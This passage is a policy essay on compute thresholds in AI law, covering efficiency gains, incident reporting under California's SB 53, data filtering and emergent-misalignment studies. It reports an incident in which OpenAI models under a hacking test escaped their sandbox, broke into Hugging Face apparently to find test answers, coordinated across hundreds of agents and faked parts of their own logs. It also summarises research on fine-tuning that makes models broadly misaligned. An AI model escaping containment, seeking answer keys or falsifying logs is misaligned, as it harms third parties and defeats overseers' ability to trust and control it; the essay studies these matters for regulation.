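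A relative threshold has problems of its own. If the largest run reaches 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold rises to 10²⁶ and leaves out most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. One developer could raise it for all its rivals by training an enormous model, even a poor one. The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may prefer to keep secret. And when another company trains a bigger model, the threshold could rise enough to exempt a model that could still help someone build a weapon.

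### How better methods weaken a fixed threshold

Rising algorithmic efficiency has the opposite effect to cheaper chips, because it lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to efficiency rising 2.8-fold a year. The estimate is based on more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023.

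Patel and Han's experiments imply a slower rate. If their 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from training recipes multiply, the total gain is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. But they measured these gains on very small runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The table below shows, for each rate, how much compute would be needed in 2026 to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023, and how long the compute needed takes to fall tenfold.

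| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute in 2026 that matches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 | Time for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's experiments) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving every 8 months) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 6.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

The right rate of algorithmic progress to assume may depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain between 2012 and 2023, compared with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier estimate. Most of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with compute. If that pattern continues, small runs will gain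 less from new methods than large ones, and a low ceiling such as MIRI's would stay effective for longer than frontier estimates suggest.

At the middle rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026, AB 1's threshold, is as capable as one trained with 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023. Measured by capability, AB 1 would therefore be more lenient than the executive order was when Biden signed it. At the slowest rate, the 2023 equivalent is 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and AB 1 would be slightly stricter.

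Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. It has to rise as budgets grow if it is meant to single out the few largest projects. If it is meant to hold capability at a fixed level, it has to fall as methods improve, unless governments slow the improvement itself. MIRI's draft treaty restricts large training runs and also aims to slow improvement by restricting research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

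As the ceiling falls, monitoring also has to cover smaller groups of chips. On the earlier assumptions, about 380 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. MIRI would require monitoring of any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would need nearly six years to complete the same run.

### Spending compute after training

Developers can also improve a model's results by giving it more inference compute, which the training total leaves out. OpenAI demonstrated this with o1 in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), using a mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students. The model answered 74% of the questions correctly with one attempt at each, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 answers. All three results used the same weights and therefore the same training compute.

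Snell and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that extra inference let a small model outperform one 14 times larger, with the same total compute, on problems the small model could sometimes solve. The larger model takes about 14 times as much compute to train on the same data (C ≈ 6ND). Extra inference helped much less on the hardest problems, where the small model almost never produced a right answer to select.

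A regulator who sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP has to account for models somewhat below it that perform like larger ones when a user pays for more attempts. The effect is limited because someone has to pay for the extra computation every time. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also see who is using unusually large amounts of computation, but it loses that ability if it publishes the weights.

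### What Anthropic disclosed

Until December 2026, the public had only outside estimates of how far below 10²⁶ FLOP developers' training compute was. Anthropic then disclosed that most of its 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including post-training, so a large hidden stage of reinforcement learning can't explain the low totals. In many cases the models used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by a pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*.

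The disclosure covers most of the company's models but not all. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. He suggested that Fable 5.0 might have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then might have cut the compute needed by a factor of three. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10²⁶ FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how training a model can take well over the threshold one year, while training an equally capable model the next year takes only the threshold amount.

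A compute threshold applies one number to developers with different methods, and to the same developer in different years. In those comparisons, compute is weakly linked to capability. More compute still improves a model if the methods stay the same, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Because California's SB 53 applies the threshold to each model separately, Anthropic could, on a plain reading, have released most of its 2026 models without having to produce a transparency report for them.

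The consequences for a treaty are more serious. backslashN was worried about Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown in which governments would publish advances in algorithms. Publishing them was supposed to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the plan assumed, a smaller cluster that is easier to hide would be enough. Another commentator in the discussion concluded that the slowdown therefore couldn't last as long.

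That conclusion depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's figures show that 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a frontier model with Anthropic's methods. A secret project would first have to discover or steal those methods, but Plan A's publication rule would remove that obstacle.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 tested California's law. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. It ran the test in an environment isolated from the outside except for a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

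Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 1,200 agents (copies of a model working on their own) had found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. Running hundreds of copies at once is another form of inference compute that isn't counted in any training total.

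SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing in August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of that office, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The threshold he meant was the severity of the incident and had nothing to do with FLOP. Under SB 53, an incident is critical in any of four cases:

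- someone steals or tampers with a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The break-in injured nobody, which rules out the first and third cases, and the damage was far below a catastrophe. Deception comes closest, since Mission Local reports that agents faked parts of their own activity logs. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED takes this exclusion to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is questionable because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. Even without the exclusion, someone would have had to show that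 the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The state did not cite the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in its decision. The threshold could matter in a future case, because the definition of a critical incident requires a "frontier model". A developer could train an equally capable hacking model with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law would exclude incidents involving that model however broadly the legislature defined incidents.

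Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said there that it was "no secret" that every frontier company was below the law's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local took her to mean the level of threat that triggers an incident report, but she could at least as plausibly have meant compute.

California's review in November led to proposals that fit this diagnosis. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that the state's Government Operations Agency recommends wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The agency also recommends baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. None of the listed recommendations changes the compute threshold.

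Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 followed three weeks later and addresses both gaps. In *RTFB*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, real enforcement and a threshold of 10²⁵.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in because it had several possible triggers. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which still uses size to decide which models it covers.

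### The dispute over 10²⁵

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, is the main public opponent of a 10²⁵ threshold. In October he attacked the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted, writing that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

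David Sacks returned to the argument on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers. The same article puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

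The arithmetic supports his point about cost. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at $7 million. If a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years, the same run would cost about $3 million by the end of 2026, which many start-ups can afford. Spending $1 million on compliance would add about a third to the cost of that run, but only about 0.3% to the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run.

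The hundredfold gap is less certain. According to figures Anthropic released four days after Sacks spoke, the training compute of some of its frontier-advancing models exceeded the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten. A threshold of 10²⁶ would spare start-ups, but it would also exclude those models.

Anthropic had responded to criticism of the draft in October, before it released those figures. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the text put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language for a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his statement and attacks the draft as too weak a regulation. The company's training figures answer Sacks better than Cimino's account of the draft's origins does, because they show that a higher threshold would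 exempt much of Anthropic's own work.

Both sides have something to gain. Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and start-ups outside the rules are cheaper to run and fund. Anthropic already has safety staff and publishes safety reports, so new duties would cost it less than they would cost a small competitor. But it would also bind itself by choosing 10²⁵, since many of its models could fall below a threshold of 10²⁶.

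Mowshowitz rejects the charge that AB 1 and SB 27 would favour the large laboratories, because the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on those companies. His argument is more convincing for SB 27, which exempts smaller developers based on their spending. Any developer that sells a model in the EU already faces duties at 10²⁵ FLOP, which reduces the additional cost of a matching American threshold.

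### Remedies

The simplest way to keep a threshold current is to let someone revise it. Under California's SB 53, only the legislature can do this, though the state's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let the state's Government Operations Agency set new thresholds from 2027, and the original definition would have stayed in place if the agency did nothing.

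An automatic formula would avoid these delays, but it needs a rate of change that everyone accepts. Over five years, the threshold would drop 24-fold if it followed Patel and Han's results, and about 4,000-fold at the fastest rate in the table of efficiency gains. A formula based on the largest training run would raise the threshold instead. An agency can weigh such evidence each year, though companies will lobby it each time.

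Financial tests deal with Sacks's objection more directly. A California Assembly committee amended SB 53 to limit its main duties to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to avoid burdening start-ups. The final law raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and developers that meet only the compute threshold have lighter duties. The drawback is that a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell has little revenue, even if its model is dangerous.

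Spending is a better test for that case. SB 27 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year, including compute and staff (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). This leaves out nearly all start-ups, but it would also leave out a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely as methods improve.

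A dollar test can also move in the wrong direction. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Two years later it would buy twice as much. The bill's effective threshold would therefore have risen as compute prices fell, while better methods were making smaller runs more capable.

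Capability triggers apply duties to a model because of what it can do. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can already designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, taking into account its benchmark results and number of users. Independent scientific experts can alert the Commission to such models. Capability triggers are the only remedy here that could catch a small model with dangerous abilities, but they come late because evaluators need a finished or partly trained model to test. The developer of a small model may also have no duty to test it or to tell anyone it exists.

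A law could combine measures and use each where it works best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, favours combining compute with other measures for most purposes. A law could use 10²⁵ FLOP as the initial filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed, and require notification and a short set of tests for every model above it. It could reserve embedded evaluators and strict security for models that perform dangerously well on the tests. Under the formula given earlier, cheap duties are worthwhile even when few of the models are dangerous. A start-up with a harmless model would pay for the tests and little else. This arrangement can't work for a ceiling, which has to forbid the run before there is a model to test.

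## Whether a compute limit constrains what a run teaches a model

A developer can count every operation honestly, stay under a carefully chosen limit and still train a dangerous model. If two runs can stay under the same limit and teach a model opposite things, the limit constrains only how much computation the developer uses, and any constraint on what the model learns has to come from elsewhere. The earlier hypothetical example of two copies of a model, one fine-tuned to refuse dangerous requests and the other to comply with them, suggests that this is possible. Several research groups have run real experiments much like it.

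### Why different data can cost the same compute

Almost all the arithmetic in training is multiplying arrays, which are tables of numbers. To multiply an array with a rows and b columns by one with b rows and c columns, a chip computes a × c results, each from b multiplications and about b additions. The total is about 2abc operations whatever numbers the arrays contain, since multiplying by −0.3 takes one operation, just as multiplying by 0.3 does.

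The model's design and the number of tokens in a batch fix the sizes of the arrays. The text affects only the values inside them. Four million tokens of chemistry and four million tokens of poetry fill arrays of the same shape, so both passes through the network take the same number of operations. The difference appears in the result of the backward pass, called the gradient, which lists the direction and size of the adjustment for every weight. In its simplest form, the update is

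new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Different text gives a different gradient, and so a different model, for the same amount of arithmetic.

Reversing a reward has an even clearer effect. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the update after each attempt is

change in weights = η × R × (direction that makes the attempt more likely)

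where R is the score. If a correct answer earns R = 1, the step makes that answer more likely. If the developer reverses the scoring so that it earns −1, the step has the same size and the opposite direction, and the answer becomes less likely. Only a minus sign has changed.

A rule on total training compute, C, only compares C with a limit, so it treats two runs with the same C identically, however different their gradients were. More accurate metering can't fix this, because even a perfect count would be the same for both runs.

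The compute count depends on content mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training material. If a reward encourages long reasoning and the average attempt grows from 500 tokens to 2,000, the same number of attempts takes about four times as much compute. Reversing a reward can therefore change the count indirectly, but a regulator can't infer the reward from the count, because a long answer may be right or wrong. A developer can also make the totals of two runs match by ending one sooner.

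Other exceptions are smaller. A passage may need more tokens in one language than in another, and some chips can skip multiplications by zero. A developer who trains until the model reaches a target score will need more steps for harder material. None of these differences reliably separates harmful from harmless training.

### Removing a subject from the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a controlled test in pretraining. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design, some on ordinary web text and some on text they had filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, which took about 3.14 × 10²² FLOP.

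O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter dropped any document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage they ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and restored those it classified as harmless. They repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the token counts equal.

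They then tested the models on biology questions used as a safe stand-in for weapons knowledge. They left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, the model judged each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Weapons-related biology, answers judged separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
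| General knowledge (MMLU, a test of 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of the biology questions, the strongly filtered model scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it knew almost nothing of what they tested. Filtering hardly changed its scores on general tests. A compute threshold would treat all three models alike, and each used about a thirtieth of the lowest limit now under discussion, MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP. Even the filter that used the most compute added only 0.83% to the total, so counting the filtering would make almost no difference.

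*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) measured a similar effect in terms of compute. Rathi and Radford chose to remove medicine because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous skills worth testing. They replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder and prevented the model from learning to predict them, rather than dropping whole documents. The passages kept their length, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives the same total with or without the filter.

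They then found that an unfiltered model would need less than a seven-thousandth of the largest filtered model's training compute to predict medical text equally badly. The highest ceiling anyone has proposed, Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times MIRI's. In this one subject, then, the choice of data made more difference than moving from MIRI's ceiling to Aguirre's would. This measure may exaggerate the filter's effect, because the filter intervenes directly in the prediction of medical words. But the filtered models also scored close to chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, and the filter's effect grew with model size.

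Filtering has limits as a safeguard. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it easily, so a search tool could replace some of the missing knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Hacking may be a hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit attackers without limiting defenders.

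Other improvements to a model can also outweigh the effect of a filter that works. Suppose a developer's old model scores 30% on a hacking test and its successor would score 90% without filtering. If removing cyberattack material from the successor's training data lowers its score to 80%, the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. This is a reason not to dismiss limits on the overall scale of training.

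### Changing the answers

Filtering changes what a model knows, while fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, can change how it behaves. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call this spread from a narrow task to general behaviour emergent misalignment.

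As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, examined the updates behind this difference in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The two datasets paired identical answers with requests of similar length, so they took nearly the same compute to process. He compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while those from different datasets were often unrelated or partly opposed. But he subtracted the average gradient before comparing them. If that average covered both datasets, the subtraction removed what they had in common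 and made them look more opposed than they were. The result is therefore good evidence that the updates differ, but weaker evidence that they would cancel out.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write both good and bad advice in reply to the same questions. Only the models fine-tuned on the bad advice became broadly misaligned.

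They also used reinforcement learning to train versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, some with a grader that rewarded accurate answers and others with one that rewarded inaccurate answers. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the model increasingly misaligned in several areas, most strongly in a version without safety training. The runs weren't matched for compute, because the models wrote their own answers and the team chose which saved version of each to test. Still, swapping the graders is close to putting a minus sign in the update formula.

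Such a run needs very little compute. If each of the 6,000 examples has 500 tokens, one pass covers 3 million tokens. For a 100-billion-parameter model, that takes 6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10⁶) = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three million times as much.

Further training can also remove misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and trained it on harmless examples. The misalignment disappeared after 200 examples, so the safe model had taken slightly more compute to train than the misaligned one.

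### How well the effect holds up

Later work confirmed the effect but found it less general than it first seemed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it in models from three families, using paired good and bad answers in medicine, finance and sport. Misalignment spread easily from one subject to another but less easily from one task to another, such as from giving advice to summarising a text. Training on good answers from almost any subject and task reversed the misalignment.

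The wording and format of the training data also affect what a model learns. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same content in another format, such as medical advice as computer code, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They could also predict before training which questions would draw the worst answers, because the original model represented those questions internally as most similar to the training data.

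Answer length complicates any claim of equal compute because longer answers contain more tokens. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one model was trained on bad, then good, then bad financial advice, using 6,000 questions that each had a safe and an unsafe answer. At first, about 40 good examples seemed to correct the model and protect it from the next round of bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the unsafe ones. Matching the lengths removed most of the rapid recovery, and bad advice could misalign the model again. The matched version is also a fairer test for compute, and the content of the answers still changed the model's behaviour in that version.

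Some of the misalignment may have little to do with harmful content. *Position* (2026), a critique of this line of research, reports that models fine-tuned on harmless but unusual tastes gave misaligned replies in 4.5% to 5.9% of their coherent answers, compared with the 4.0% another group had found after training on insecure code. Mixing in ordinary data can also weaken the effect. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of each training set was normal conversation, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, with 18% of its answers misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that training on wrong answers written by people, rather than generated by a model, caused broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent.

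A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a few thousand bad examples will corrupt every model. The equal-compute argument doesn't depend on that assumption, because it requires only that some pairs of runs use the same total compute and have different effects. The biology filter alone provides such a pair, without any claim about how misbehaviour spreads.

### What a ceiling does limit

A supporter of ceilings can accept all this and reply that a short run can't take a model far in any direction. This reply has a sound mathematical basis. Let B be the number of tokens in a batch. A run that uses C operations adjusts the weights about C ÷ 6NB times. If no adjustment moves the weights by more than a distance d, the whole run can't move them further from their starting point than

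d × C ÷ 6NB

whatever the data contain. The models in *Deep Ignorance* went through about 131,000 adjustments. With the same batches and design, half the compute would have allowed about 65,000.

The reply is most convincing for a model trained from scratch. Its weights start as random numbers, so it has to learn language before it can learn virology. With the training method fixed, a tenth of the compute gives a model that predicts text worse and is usually less capable. The developer can choose which subjects to neglect, but can't get the full benefit of the larger run in all of them. A low enough ceiling therefore rules out useful skills as well as dangerous ones, including dangerous skills that nobody thought to test for. A filter can't rule out skills nobody thought of, because someone has to decide in advance what to remove.

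A compute ceiling doesn't limit every skill equally. A developer who cares about one subject can devote most of the training tokens to it and produce a model that is better in that subject than a general model trained under the same ceiling. This is why the 2023 executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

How much a compute limit constrains a run also depends on the training method. Halving the batch size doubles the number of weight updates for the same compute, though each may be less useful, and a higher learning rate makes each update larger. Better algorithms improve the model more per operation. How far the weights move is also a poor guide to harm, because a small change in them can change behaviour a lot.

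The reply is weakest when the run starts from a strong model. If a rule counted each run separately, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would be more than five million times the compute used by the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP fine-tune. California and the European Commission avoid this by adding the original training to the total. But if the original model took 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the remaining 10²³ would still allow more than 50,000 such fine-tunes, and one might be enough to change the model's behaviour.

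Small training runs are much better at redirecting knowledge a model already has than at adding new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, about 0.06% of the number used in the original training. Filtering withstood this better than any other safeguard the group tested. When models had learned the biology and were then trained to suppress it, the suppression was much easier to undo, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to bring back much of their knowledge.

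A ceiling on total compute can therefore limit the knowledge and skills a model acquires over a long run, at least while methods stay the same. It has much less effect on whether the model uses them to help or to harm. This difference explains why fine-tuning on wrong answers took only thousands of examples, while hundreds of millions of tokens did not fully replace missing knowledge of biology. The distinction isn't absolute, because reasoning training can produce large gains with a fraction of the original compute, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

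Chip monitoring would also miss the smaller runs. Each attempt to restore the model's biology knowledge took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, and MIRI would require monitoring only above 16 H100s, which is far more computing capacity.

### What scrutiny can add

A threshold that triggers testing only selects models for examination, and the examiners can look at anything, including the training data and the model's behaviour. The filtered and unfiltered models don't need to have different compute counts if a biology test will distinguish them later. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds on this basis, and the equal-compute argument doesn't undermine their position as long as the model reaches the examiners.

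Many harmful changes to a model happen after pretraining or outside the company that pretrained it. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning adds little to the total, and outside companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so recounting each time would be a heavy burden. These are good reasons to keep the count simple, but counting only pretraining misses the large gains that post-training can bring.

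Heim and Koessler answer that evaluators should fine-tune a model to bring out everything it can do, and should test it again periodically or when it becomes the basis of a new model family. This works well for knowledge, because an evaluator who fine-tunes the model can see what a later user could extract. Changes in behaviour are harder to anticipate. A customer could fine-tune an approved model on bad advice the day after the evaluation, and the next periodic check might be months away. A model below the threshold may never be examined.

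Examiners also have to test for the right problem. Rao and colleagues gave their misaligned model a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and found no strong signal. The model's problem was that it gave harmful answers to harmless questions, so an examiner who used only the standard test could have passed it.

Inspecting the training data can fail too. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model answer everyday questions, removed the answers that another AI model judged harmful, and trained an ordinary student model on the rest. In one comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions before this training and 58% afterwards. When the teacher had answered only mathematics problems, the rate still rose to 26%. Student and teacher started from the same weights, so the result may not apply to unrelated models.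 But developers often train one version of a model on the output of another, and an inspector who read the training text might find nothing wrong with it.

A threshold can therefore lead to the right examination if the rules also require testing the finished model and retesting it after significant changes. A ceiling triggers no such tests for the runs it allows. If a treaty permits every run below 10²⁴ FLOP and has no rule on data, testing or use, it permits both models in each of these comparisons.

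### When the count becomes a target

The experiments so far compare models whose developers had no reason to manipulate the compute total, but a legal compute limit gives them one. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past training runs may show a close link between compute and capability because developers had nothing to gain by breaking that link.

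The Canadian AI company Cohere raised this problem soon after the first thresholds appeared, in a short guide for policymakers called *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). The guide draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who then led the company's research group. It notes that thresholds work well in some other fields, such as medicine, where doctors use one for low birth weight. The comparison also helps explain Goodhart's law, because developers can adjust a training run to stay under a threshold, while a baby's birth weight doesn't change in response to one.

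Hooker mainly argued that compute isn't the same as capability, and capability isn't the same as risk. Better data, fine-tuning and new architectures improve a model without a matching rise in compute, and the risk it poses also depends on what it learned and how people use it. As evidence, the guide cites small models that beat much larger ones, such as Cohere's own 8-billion-parameter Aya 23, which outperformed the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

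This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by parameters instead of compute, and a small model trained on enough text can take as much compute to train as a large one. The models also came from different years and used different methods. Such comparisons are good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date, but they don't show that extra compute is useless to a developer whose methods stay the same. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had identified real challenges but had neglected the limited purpose thresholds are meant to serve. Cohere had a commercial interest in the rules, since it trains language models.

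Anthropic's 2026 disclosure supports Hooker's point about capability, but it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated the compute count. Companies save money by training with less compute whether or not a law exists. A company that improves its algorithms to stay below a threshold would report the same numbers as one that improves them to cut costs, so the effect of Goodhart's law is hard to detect here.

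A strict ceiling would give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that need less compute, but it might also stop them from finding those methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines this possibility using 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many of those experiments would have fitted under various caps.

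About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible if each research project had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer took only 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so they could be run 25,000 times within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Nine of the improvements needed almost no training compute because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, although some of these required many chips for testing.

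Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which is inconvenient for his employer, MIRI, because it favours a strict ceiling. He left out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the discoveries took more compute than he estimated. But he also assumed that researchers wouldn't adapt. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and concentrate on methods that work with little compute.

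The caps may matter more for future discoveries. The compute used to find improvements that needed a significant amount of it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement of this kind will need about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap at that level could then block about half of such work, unless researchers learn to do it with less compute. Barnett's data exclude post-training, where experiments may need less compute, and the unpublished methods of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

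A ceiling would also make careful data selection more valuable. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared ordinary web text with quality-filtered versions. The filtered text gave better models at small compute budgets, but with enough compute, larger models did best on the unfiltered text because they could learn something even from poor documents. For a collection of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that this reversal might occur at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a thousand times Aguirre's ceiling and a million times MIRI's, so developers under either one would still have good reason to filter their data.

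## Limiting pretraining loss or a capability score instead

A limit could apply to a trained model's performance instead of its training compute, such as how well the model predicts text or how well it does on a large set of tests. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on prediction, and he published figures for OpenAI's own models. Anthropic published its figures twelve days later, along with reasons to be wary of the idea.

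### Calculating log-perplexity

Pachocki's measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. An evaluator gives a pretrained model some text and looks up the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next, then averages the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to that power, about 3.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, for a log-perplexity of 0.79 and a perplexity of 2.2.

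Log-perplexity reflects improvements in training methods, which a count of operations misses. Suppose a developer trains two models a year apart with 10²⁶ FLOP each, and in between finds a method that makes training three times as efficient. At the scaling exponent of 0.05 from 2020, the second model's loss would be about 5% lower, for example 0.76 instead of 0.80. The developer could also use the new method to train a model that reaches 0.80 with a third of the compute. Unlike a compute limit, a loss limit would treat this model the same as the equally good first one.

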